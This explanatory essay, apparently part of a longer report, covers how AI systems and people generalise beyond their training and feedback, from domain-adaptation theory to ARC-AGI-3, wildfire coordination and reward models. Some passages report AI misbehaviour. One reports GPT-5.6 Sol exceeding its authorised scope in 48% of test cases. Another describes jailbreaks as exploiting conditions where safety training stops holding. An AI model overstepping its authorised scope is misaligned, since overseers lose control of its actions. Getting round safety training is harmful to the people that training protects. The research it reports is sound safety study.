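A developer who tested the model only in California would have had no reason to avoid the largest version. The columns added in that version tended to differ more in distribution between the two states. The experiment shows an association but does not test the theorem, because the researchers compared the columns one at a time and nobody knows the true rule for income.

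### What earlier theory requires

Earlier researchers looked for conditions under which a system trained in one setting will work in another, a problem known as domain adaptation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that, apart from a term for sampling error, is

error in the new setting ≤ error in the training setting + ½ × divergence + λ

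The divergence measures how much the two settings differ, based on how often pairs of the available rules disagree. It is twice the largest difference, across all pairs, between a pair's disagreement rate in training and its rate in the new setting. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single rule achieves across both settings.

Their example is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used by someone new. If the error in training is 2%, half the divergence is 5% and λ is 3%, the filter will be wrong on at most 10% of the new user's messages. The developer can estimate the divergence without spam labels by training a classifier to tell the old messages from the new ones. Estimating λ requires labels from the new user. λ will be small if people largely agree on what counts as spam, but the developer cannot confirm that agreement from the old data.

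In the red pixel case, this bound shows only that the error is at most 100%. The sensible rule and the reversing rule never disagree in training and always disagree on photos with yellow corners, so half the divergence is 1. The sparse-feature theorem is more informative here, because changing the pixel does not affect a learner that has chosen the sensible rule.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies learners that receive labelled examples from the training setting and unlabelled ones from the new setting. Many methods for this problem assume that the right answer for any given case is the same in both settings and only the mix of cases changes. The paper shows that this assumption is not enough on its own, however clever the learner. It constructs two possible sets of right answers that agree on every training case and are opposite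 on every case in the new setting. The learner receives the same data either way, so whatever rule it produces, its error rates in the new setting under the two sets add up to 100%. For any learner and any amount of data, there is therefore a set of right answers under which it has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on at least half of the new cases.

The usual assumption does not prevent this. No case occurs in both settings, so the two truths satisfy the assumption automatically. A guarantee of this kind requires both a small divergence and a small λ, so adding only one of them to the assumption is not enough.

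A common remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new setting. The same researchers describe two problems with identical training data in which this has opposite effects. It reduces the error rate in the new setting from 100% to almost zero in one problem, and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, the purpose of theory about new distributions is to make the necessary assumptions explicit.

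### Why training picks up spurious features

The results so far explain why a learner could end up with a bad rule, but not why training would favour one. The red pixel never varied, so training did not particularly favour using it. Many real failures involve a spurious feature, which predicts the right answer in training but not in the new setting, such as the circles drawn on skin images. If most cows in the training photos stand on grass and most camels stand on sand, a classifier will often rely partly on the background.

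Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* that a model can rely on the background even when neither of two earlier explanations applies. One is that the animal's shape is not always clear, so the background adds useful information. The other is that the background is easier to learn. In the tasks they analysed, a simple rule based on shape gets every example right, while the background is sometimes misleading even in training. They identified two causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

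Geometric skew concerns the size of the weights. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and chooses a class by whether the total is positive or negative. With enough training, it approaches the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Nagarajan and colleagues found that fitting more examples by shape alone requires larger weights, probably because a larger set includes more difficult examples. The classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the background to fit the many typical examples. The weights on shape then need to be only large enough for the few atypical ones, such as cows on sand.

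Let R be the size of the shape weights needed for the atypical examples alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the background has a value of +1 or −1, its weight in the final classifier is at least 1 − 2√R. When R is 0.04, this is 0.6. Switching the background then changes the score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example that had a score of 1. With fewer atypical examples, R is smaller and the classifier relies more on the background.

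Statistical skew arises because training stops too early. At the start, every example has about the same loss, so the first updates follow the majority. In the simplest version of the task, if the background matches the label in 90% of examples, the weight on background rises by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for every 1 that the weight on shape rises. Later updates would remove this reliance, but they shrink as the loss falls. The background's influence relative to shape can decline as slowly as 1/log(t), where t is the training time. At that rate, its relative influence at step 1,000 would not halve until step 1,000,000.

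To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change which weights fit the data, so they create no geometric skew. Networks trained on the duplicated set still relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced set.

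The mathematical results apply only to linear classifiers, but other experiments in the paper suggest that larger networks have similar weaknesses. In one, the researchers added a line to every training image and made the line brighter in the test images. Accuracy fell by at least 27%, even though the line, much like the red pixel, carried no information about the class. Failures of that kind are therefore more plausible than they sound.

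### Would an ideal predictor make the same mistakes?

Some classifiers use water in the background to distinguish water birds from land birds. Ebtekar and colleagues ask whether this is a failure of the learning algorithm or the best inference the training data supports. They propose comparing the classifier with an ideal predictor.

Solomonoff induction is an idealised prediction method from the 1960s that combines the predictions of all possible computer programs. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every additional bit of length, and programs that predict the data well gain weight at the expense of the others. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes a predictor as universally reliable if its predictions converge on the true probabilities for every pattern that a computer could generate. The method achieves this in theory, but no computer can carry it out exactly, because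 there is no general way to tell which programs will ever produce an answer.

If some program 1,000 bits long predicts a sequence well, the ideal predictor's total loss is at most 1,000 bits higher than that program's, however long the sequence is. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another predictor can do substantially better than the ideal one only if it contains additional information about the data. If the ideal predictor avoided the mistake with the water birds, a better general-purpose algorithm might avoid it too. If it made the same mistake, a better algorithm would not help, and developers would need to supply whatever information leads people to a different conclusion. Ebtekar and colleagues do not calculate what the ideal predictor would do with the photos.

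Whether an ideal predictor would learn the right rule probably depends on the exceptions in the data. In the tasks that Nagarajan and colleagues studied, shape always predicted the correct label, while the background was sometimes misleading. Given enough examples, the ideal predictor should come to favour shape, which suggests that the training procedure is at fault when a system relies on the background. If every water bird in the training data were on water and every land bird on land, a rule based on background would fit as perfectly as one based on shape. A program that detects water might well be shorter than one that recognises a duck, in which case even the ideal predictor could prefer the wrong rule. People do better because they already know, from sources other than these photos, that a duck on a lawn is still a duck.

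Real systems only approximate the ideal predictor, which adds errors. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) compares upper limits on the errors of the ideal predictor and an approximate one in an environment to which the ideal initially gives weight w. The ideal predictor's limit grows in proportion to log(1/w). The approximate predictor's limit has an additional term, η/w, where η reflects the quality of the approximation. If w is one in a million and η is 0.001, the logarithm is about 14 and the additional term is 1,000. These are limits, not measured errors, but they suggest that approximation could do the most damage in environments that seemed unlikely at the start. The paper's theorem on changes of distribution also requires that no environment become more than a fixed number of times as likely as it was in training. As with the weight ratio, this excludes any environment to which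 training gave no weight.

Ebtekar and colleagues invent the word "saferous", meaning safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout an AI system's training, the safe responses it is trained on are also saferous, and developers cannot tell from the data which of the two it has learned. They suggest that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, work by changing a condition of this kind. Developers can add examples in which such a condition fails, but only if they have thought of that condition.

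## How AI systems perform on situations they were not trained on

Theory doesn't predict how a system will behave in a novel situation, so researchers have to test it. As of late 2026, results vary widely. The leading AI models master games they have never seen and solve old mathematical problems, while some other learned systems do worse than random choice when conditions change.

### Games without instructions

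ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

To make each game novel, the designers used no words, numbers or familiar symbols and avoided anything close to an existing video game. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) also describes a check on pairs of the new games. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. It published 25 games as a demonstration and keeps the other 110 private for scoring.

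Scores depend on how quickly a system learns. For each level, the foundation compares the number of actions a good human player needed with the number the AI system needed:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If a person completes a level in 10 actions, a system that takes 100 therefore scores 1% on it. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. The foundation also caps the ratio at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut cannot make up for many failures.

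In March 2026 the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and the leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on a setup adapted to it and, as Faisal reports, 70.3% on the standard one. ARC Prize's *Results* page also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Smaller models remain far behind. Inkling 2 Small, released by Thinking Machines in November, scores 81.7% on ARC Prize's earlier puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

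The two setups differ in what the model can remember. On the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, condensing it when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the standard setup, but Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The gap between 70.3% and 100% therefore probably reflects memory more than the ability to infer rules. The gap still matters in practice, because a product that discards a model's reasoning between steps may handle unfamiliar tasks much less well than the model's best score suggests.

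ARC Prize found that the September version of GPT-6 Astra wrote down rules, positions and plans in its own shorthand as it played. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a route-finding program for a maze game, added rules for combat and moving guards as it encountered them, and checked its predictions against what happened. On the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, so it was not winning by trying every option. However, a run on 55 games cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, while the human testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it.

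Much cheaper systems use a similar method. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that ran offline on a single graphics card for nine hours. It tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about a game's rules, then records in files which guesses it has confirmed or ruled out. Playing the games does not change the model's weights, so everything it learns about a game is in its working text and those files. The entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

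### Mathematics, and what the successes have in common

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score at about 5% when the benchmark came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a revised version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

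Those problems had answers that their authors already knew, but AI systems have also settled questions whose answers nobody knew. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, these include the cycle double cover conjecture, which OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved. The conjecture says that in any network of points and lines where no single line holds two parts together, one can choose a set of loops that covers every line exactly twice.

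In December, Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude on the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every operator that transforms a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller region of that space, of a suitable kind, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), by the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

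In all these cases, the system could find out whether an idea worked. In mathematics, it can test a conjecture on small examples or look for gaps in the argument without waiting for a proof checker. Even ARC-AGI-2, which has no moves, allows such a check. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A model can write its guess as a program and check whether the program reproduces the examples. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on these puzzles in May 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 95.8%.

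The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper, written when scores were still very low, gives two conditions for automating a field with reasoning models. The underlying model must know enough about the field, and the field must offer an exact measure of correctness. The later scores on the games cast some doubt on the first condition, since a player needs little more than basic ideas about objects, shapes and motion, but they are consistent with the second. However, researchers can build tests and companies can train models most easily where someone can check the answers, so the list of successes would lean towards such tasks even if models were equally good at others.

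### A coordinator that cannot experiment

Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026), in *Brittle by Design?*, tested a system that cannot experiment before it acts. Their coordinator directs ten simulated aircraft fighting a wildfire. Every ten minutes it receives data on the fire, the weather and the aircraft, and assigns each aircraft one of 17 tactics. The mission score is 1 minus the average damage on four measures (burnt area, cost, emissions and casualties), each expressed as a share of the worst possible damage, with a further 1 subtracted if the fire escapes the region.

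The researchers trained three versions by reinforcement learning, each on 150,000 simulated fires. The first was trained only in a model of Palisades, the coastal California town that burned in January 2025. The second was trained only in a harder, fictional setting in the Pyrenees, and the third in both. The researchers then stopped the training and tested each version on 1,000 fires in each setting, and on another 1,000 on the Greek island of Salamis, where none had been trained. For comparison, they ran random tactics and a fixed rule that sends some aircraft to protect water sources and the others to protect towns. The table gives the average scores.

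| Coordinator | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Trained on the Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

The Palisades coordinator performed excellently in the Palisades, no better than random tactics in the Pyrenees, and worse than random on Salamis. Its Palisades score did not indicate this weakness. The coordinator with experience of both the Palisades and the Pyrenees had the highest average score in every setting, although its lead over the Pyrenees coordinator was small on Salamis and negligible in the Pyrenees.

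Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that the Palisades fires were too easy for a coordinator to gain much from learning better tactics, since random tactics contained 88% of them. In the Pyrenees, random tactics contained only 5.5%, so a coordinator trained there had to learn better ones, which also worked elsewhere. If they are right, a novel setting is less of a problem when the training was demanding enough, but a developer may not know in advance which training setting is demanding in the right way.

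Variety within a single setting mattered too. The researchers trained another coordinator on Pyrenees fires that all started at the same point. It scored 0.927 on fires from that point and −0.069 on fires that started elsewhere in the same four-square-kilometre area. Training on the same fire another 150,000 times would presumably not have improved the second score.

The researchers also ran tests in weather hotter, drier and windier than any in training. In Palisades, the three coordinators' scores fell from between 0.94 and 0.97 in normal weather to between 0.33 and 0.38, and far more of their missions failed. Random tactics fell further, from 0.86 to 0.12, so the coordinators' advantage over them grew. Some of those fires may have been impossible for ten aircraft to contain with any tactics.

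The coordinator observes the effects of its actions, as GPT-6 Astra does, but unlike Astra it keeps no notes, cannot restart a fire after trying a tactic, and does not revise its policy during a mission. It is also a small network with no knowledge of the world beyond its simulated fires. The experiment cannot show which of these differences matters most.

### Misleading features and false confidence

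Even a system with broad knowledge can make mistakes when a feature that is usually informative becomes misleading. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* with models that answer questions about images. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model answers that it is raining. In another, someone is walking with ski poles and the model answers that they are skiing.

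To find such cases, the researchers examined the 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o got wrong out of 55,911 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out mistakes that seemed to come from a spurious feature. For each of these mistakes, the researchers generated ten images with the feature and ten without it, and kept the question only if the feature lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 percentage points or more. This left 124 questions, each with a different kind of misleading feature.

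All 15 models tested did worse on the original 124 images than random guessing, which would get 40.7% right. The best scored 37.9%. The same models got between 64% and 85% of ordinary questions right. The scores are low partly because of how the images were selected. This is most obvious for GPT-4o, since the researchers started from its mistakes. But Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not used in the selection and still scored only 27%, which suggests that models from different companies rely on similar shortcuts. On the generated images, which were simpler, OpenAI's o3 scored 50%, somewhat better than chance. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not show how today's best models would do.

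Asking the models to reason step by step helped little. Warning them about misleading features raised GPT-4o's score on the original images from 16% to 42%, barely above chance. Further training worked better. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on some kinds of misleading feature and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 45.6% after training on original images and to 78.4% after training on the generated ones, so what it learned evidently applied beyond the kinds of feature it was trained on. It also became 14% less accurate on ordinary questions, probably because the shortcuts it had stopped using usually give the right answer.

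Developers could manage such weaknesses if they had a reliable warning that a system was about to perform badly. Several methods estimate a system's accuracy in a new setting without using the right answers there, for example from how confident the system is or how often different systems agree. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 data sets, using 1,444 trained models, most of them image classifiers. Each method was scored on how well it ranked the models by accuracy. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no relationship and −1 means a reversed ranking. The paper counted methods scoring above 0.7 as effective.

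Up to nine of the ten methods were effective when the new images were artificially blurred or distorted copies of familiar ones. The study also included three data sets in which a strong spurious feature from training became misleading. One consists of water birds photographed on land, and another of blond men, after training on data in which most blond people were women. No method was effective on the blond men, and only one was effective on each of the other two data sets. On the water birds, two methods scored −0.96 and −0.88, so a developer who followed them would have chosen some of the worst models.

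Yu and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. A classifier that has learned to associate blond hair with women will label, with high confidence, a blond man as not blond. The same methods worked much better on other groups of images without a strong spurious feature. But no method was effective on two sets of wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations, so spurious features are not the only cause of failure.

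### Whether trained values carry over

Developers also use alignment training to teach models to act on values such as honesty, and they need those values to hold in situations that the training did not include. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, compared several kinds of alignment training on older Claude models. One test put the model in fictional dilemmas in which it could misbehave. Training directly on similar cases improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour.

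Training that was less similar to the test transferred better. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. It also helped to train on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

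One possible explanation is underdetermination, which means that more than one rule fits the same training data. If a model is trained on a narrow set of dilemmas, the data fits both a rule of behaving well in general and a rule of behaving well only in dilemmas of that type. Fewer of these narrow rules fit data that includes varied advice and explicit reasons. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

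Such success does not seem to be the norm. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies the inner workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not an experimental result, but his team examines these models unusually closely.

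After an earlier incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorised scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement on a known problem, but Kutasov and colleagues' results show that a good score on one test may not carry over to others, particularly if the training included cases like those in the first test.

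### Is the weakness inherent?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* that neural networks will always be unreliable far from their training examples. He bases this partly on experiments he published in 1998, in which small networks generalised slightly beyond their examples but failed systematically further away. He attributes this to how networks learn, which ties their outputs to particular examples and does not produce sufficiently abstract rules.

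Marcus contrasts this with how people form the past tense in English. Someone who has never heard the invented verb "outgorbachev" can still produce "outgorbacheved", because the rule "add -ed" applies to any verb, however strange it sounds. He therefore favours hybrid systems that combine a neural network with explicit rules.

A strict version of Marcus's claim is hard to reconcile with the ARC-AGI-3 scores. The games were new to the models, and the designers had deliberately made the private games different from the public examples. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus calls the model impressive and sees its symbolic notes as vindicating his long campaign for systems that build explicit models of the world. He says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

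Marcus seems to have been right that abstract rules matter, since Astra succeeded by working them out. But the standard setup supplied no separate rule-based component. The model found the rules and wrote them down itself, which his earlier argument implied a neural network could not do reliably. OpenAI has published too little about how Astra works internally to say whether some other component helped.

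The opposing view is that broader training keeps turning novel cases into familiar ones. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how this can happen. A developer has a model invent puzzles similar to those in a benchmark and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, most new ones resemble some the model has already trained on. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used ARC-AGI's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

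The experiments partly support this view. Training on two kinds of fire produced the best coordinator for a third, and training on some misleading features helped with others. But the experiments also show the view's limits, since the 150,000 fires from a single starting point added practice but not variety. Someone has to know which features to vary and be able to score the results, which is difficult for ethical behaviour. The foundation points out that assembling the knowledge and automatic checks for a new field is expensive, so companies will start with the fields that repay the cost.

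The two views may also be less opposed than they appear. Guessing a rule, testing it and writing down the result is a procedure that models can practise on thousands of programming and mathematics tasks. A model could therefore be well practised in this procedure even when the game is new to it. That would explain why the best models do so well in novel situations that let them experiment, but it gives no assurance that they will do well when they cannot experiment.

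The evidence on that second group is weak. Most of the clear failures come from small systems or models more than a year old, while the successes come from the best models of late 2026. A better test of Marcus's claim would give one of the late-2026 models a single attempt at a novel problem, with no feedback on whether its approach was working. Such tests are hard to build for the situations that matter most, because the people setting the test may not know the right answer.

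## What happens when feedback is missing, late or misleading

A system that plays an unfamiliar game finds out within seconds whether a move worked. Many important decisions get much worse feedback, and psychologists have long studied how this affects human judgement. Hogarth and colleagues call a learning environment "kind" if it gives plentiful, accurate feedback that links each outcome to the action or judgement behind it, and "wicked" if feedback is poor, misleading or missing.

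One example is a doctor in an early 20th-century New York hospital who was known for recognising typhoid fever in its early stages. He believed he could detect the disease from the appearance of the tongue, so he felt his patients' tongues before making his forecasts. He was always right, because he did not wash his hands and was infecting the patients himself. Each new case seemed to confirm his skill, so further experience could only have made him more confident.

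### When experience makes people reliable

Gary Klein studied the skill of experts such as firefighters, while Daniel Kahneman studied errors in intuition. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they settled on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably accompany whatever the person is trying to judge, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them.

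Some nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. An infection produces early physical changes, and an experienced nurse has seen many sick babies and found out what was wrong with them. These nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers went through past incidents with them and identified the cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

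People who pick stocks get plenty of practice but probably lack valid cues, because a stock's price should already reflect any public information that would help to predict it. Kahneman and Klein also cite Philip Tetlock's research on long-term political forecasts, in which experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think such forecasts are impossible because history is too complex. If so, better feedback would show the experts how often they were wrong without making them much more accurate. But chance alone does not make an environment wicked. Poker players lose many good bets, yet they get better at recognising good bets with practice.

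Confidence is a poor guide to whether the two conditions hold. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. The image classifiers that mislabelled blond men were also confident when they were wrong.

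Expertise is also uneven within a single job. Auditors may be good at checking how much money customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein believe this is typical of professionals, so the "jagged" abilities of AI systems have a human counterpart.

### Four ways feedback can fail

Feedback is sometimes absent. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home may never hear whether the diagnosis was right. Following up with patients would fix this, at some expense.

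Late feedback is hard to fix. A lender that approves 100 five-year loans a week will have approved about 26,000 before the first ones end. By then the economy and the applicants may have changed, so the lender may be learning about conditions that no longer exist. Simulation can give faster feedback, as it does for developers of driverless cars, but only if someone already understands the situation well enough to model it.

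Misleading feedback can be worse than none, as it was for the typhoid doctor's patients. The doctor needed a comparison, such as a group of patients he did not touch, because more of the same experience would not have helped him.

Feedback may also be accurate but available only for the option someone chose. Lending is a well-studied example. A lender uses a scoring model to predict which applicants will repay. The lender sees whether the applicants it approves repay, but never learns whether those it rejected would have.

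Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and the lender uses a scorecard to approve 600, of whom 30 default. Of the 400 it rejects, 120 would have defaulted and 280 would have repaid. The scorecard was right about 570 of the 600 approved applicants, or 95%. If each rejection counts as a prediction of default, it was right about only 690 of the 1,000 applicants, or 69%. The lender can calculate only the first figure, because it never learns whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that testing a scorecard on accepted clients overstates its performance, because they are the applicants who looked least risky.

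The lender can also discover some mistakes more easily than others. If its scorecard is too generous to self-employed people, the lender will eventually see more of them default, but if the scorecard is so harsh that it rejects almost all of them, the lender will collect hardly any evidence of the mistake. Hogarth and colleagues describe a similar "hot stove" effect, in which managers abandon a new process after an early bad result and never find out whether it would have worked.

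Giving more weight to accepted clients who resemble the rejected ones does not help with kinds of applicant the lender has never accepted, because its repayment data includes none of them. A further difficulty arises if staff sometimes overrule the scorecard, for example by rejecting someone whose unpaid debt led to a court judgment that the scorecard does not take into account. Accepted and rejected applicants with identical scores may then carry different risks.

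The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the applicants a lender would normally reject. If the lender in the example approved 40 of those 400 people, it could expect about 12 defaults. It could then estimate the default rate among rejected applicants at around 30%, give or take 14 percentage points. A lender can usually absorb a dozen bad loans, but in other fields a single experiment of this kind could do irreparable harm.

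Kozodoi and colleagues used a sample of randomly approved loans from a real micro-lending business to test cheaper remedies. One was to guess the missing outcomes and add some of the rejected applicants to the training data, which brought only modest improvements. Another was to leave the scorecard unchanged and correct the estimate of its accuracy, using prior knowledge about how many rejected applicants would have defaulted. When they used the corrected estimates to decide what share of applicants to accept, profit rose by about 8%, a larger benefit than they got from guessing the missing outcomes.

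### How a verifier trains a model

In mathematics and programming, AI developers can create a much kinder environment. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, use a typical form of reinforcement learning with a verifier. The model receives a maths problem and writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities. The verifier ignores the working and compares the final answer with a stored correct one:

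reward = 1 if the answers match, 0 if they do not

Meanwhile, a second network called the critic learns to predict the reward. The training procedure then calculates

advantage = reward − predicted reward

If the critic predicted 0.3, a correct solution has an advantage of 0.7 and a wrong one −0.3. The procedure makes the tokens in a solution more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It gives no extra credit for changing a token's probability by more than 20% in one round, which limits the influence of a few lucky answers.

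This feedback is crude. It gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, and it doesn't show where a wrong solution failed. The large number of solutions marked makes up for much of this. In the researchers' main mathematics run, the verifier marked about 61,000 solutions in 2.6 hours, or more than six a second. The model attempted each problem about a dozen times on average, so it could compare the results of different approaches to the same problem, whereas a lender cannot both approve and reject the same applicant to compare the outcomes.

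The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If the model never solves a certain kind of problem, the reward and the predicted reward will both be close to zero, and so will the advantage. The verifier is then almost useless for training, even though it is perfectly accurate.

### When no verifier exists

For open-ended requests, a reward model takes the verifier's place. In the usual method, people choose between pairs of responses, and the reward model learns from their choices to give each response a score such that

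probability that people prefer A to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is the S-shaped curve from the formula for recalling references. A lead of two points corresponds to an 88% chance that people will prefer A. The trained reward model can score any number of new responses without asking anyone.

The reward model is a learned system, so its scores are least trustworthy for responses unlike those that people compared. Developers often subtract a penalty that grows as the model being trained behaves less like its starting version, although Yin and colleagues set this penalty to zero.

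Their experiment separated the effect of the reward from that of the training prompts. Every run started from the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, used the same optimiser and trained on 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many fields with known answers, or open-ended chat requests. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems and programming tasks each model solved. The last column shows how often another language model rated each model's answers above a competitor's on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation, after adjusting for length.

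| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics | Programming | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many fields | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many fields | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training with a verifier raised the mathematics and programming scores but left the open-ended score between 30 and 35. More data of the same kind does not seem to raise it, since an earlier model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts scored 30.3. Changing only the reward helped a little with mathematics prompts and considerably more with questions from many fields, probably because good answers to those questions differ in more than the final result.

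Training with the reward model on chat prompts produced the best open-ended score and almost matched training with the verifier in mathematics, even though the reward model was never given a correct answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that people's preferences partly reflect correctness and good reasoning, so the reward model learns something about both. The starting model may also have had most of the mathematical ability already, since training on just 1,000 chat prompts produced much of the gain. Training with the verifier still scored slightly higher on the hardest competition problems, at 14.3% against 11.7%.

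The pattern was the same with a model twice the size. But the open-ended scores depended heavily on the judge. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as judge, the score for chat training fell from 61.2 to 21.9, and the two verifier scores fell to 8.9 and 11.4. The order stayed the same, but both judges are language models, so the result does not show how much more useful people would find the answers. The tests also covered only small models and single replies, so they provide no evidence about long projects in which an early misjudgement takes weeks to show.

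### Is progress faster where checking is cheap?

AI systems that learn from many marked attempts should improve fastest at tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that progress sped up on three of four measures. The main cause appears to be reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering and usually receive more reinforcement learning. On these three measures, they improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three draw mostly on mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

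The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but its scoring is automatic, so it is not an example of a task that is hard to check. It also limits models to five attempts at submitting working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained them for such restricted conditions. These results therefore show faster progress on some tasks that are easy to check but provide little evidence about tasks that are not.

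*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a more direct comparison for software engineering (SWE). It compares time horizons, where a model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2026 Redwood Research estimated that the time horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on a widely used set of tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It had previously expected a factor of about four. The estimate relies partly on one researcher's trials, including two large software projects in which AI agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work.

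Redwood Research argues that easy checking helps in two ways. Developers can use the checks to train a model, and the model can use them again while it works. An agent can write a set of tests, run its program, fix what fails and repeat, so a bad decision early on rarely ruins the project. On some tasks the developer can check the result but the model cannot, so the checks help only in training. Redwood Research thinks that losing the checks during the work makes more difference than then losing them in training as well. If so, a model trained with excellent feedback may still do much worse once it has to act without any. Judgement in less clear-cut cases was also improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks.

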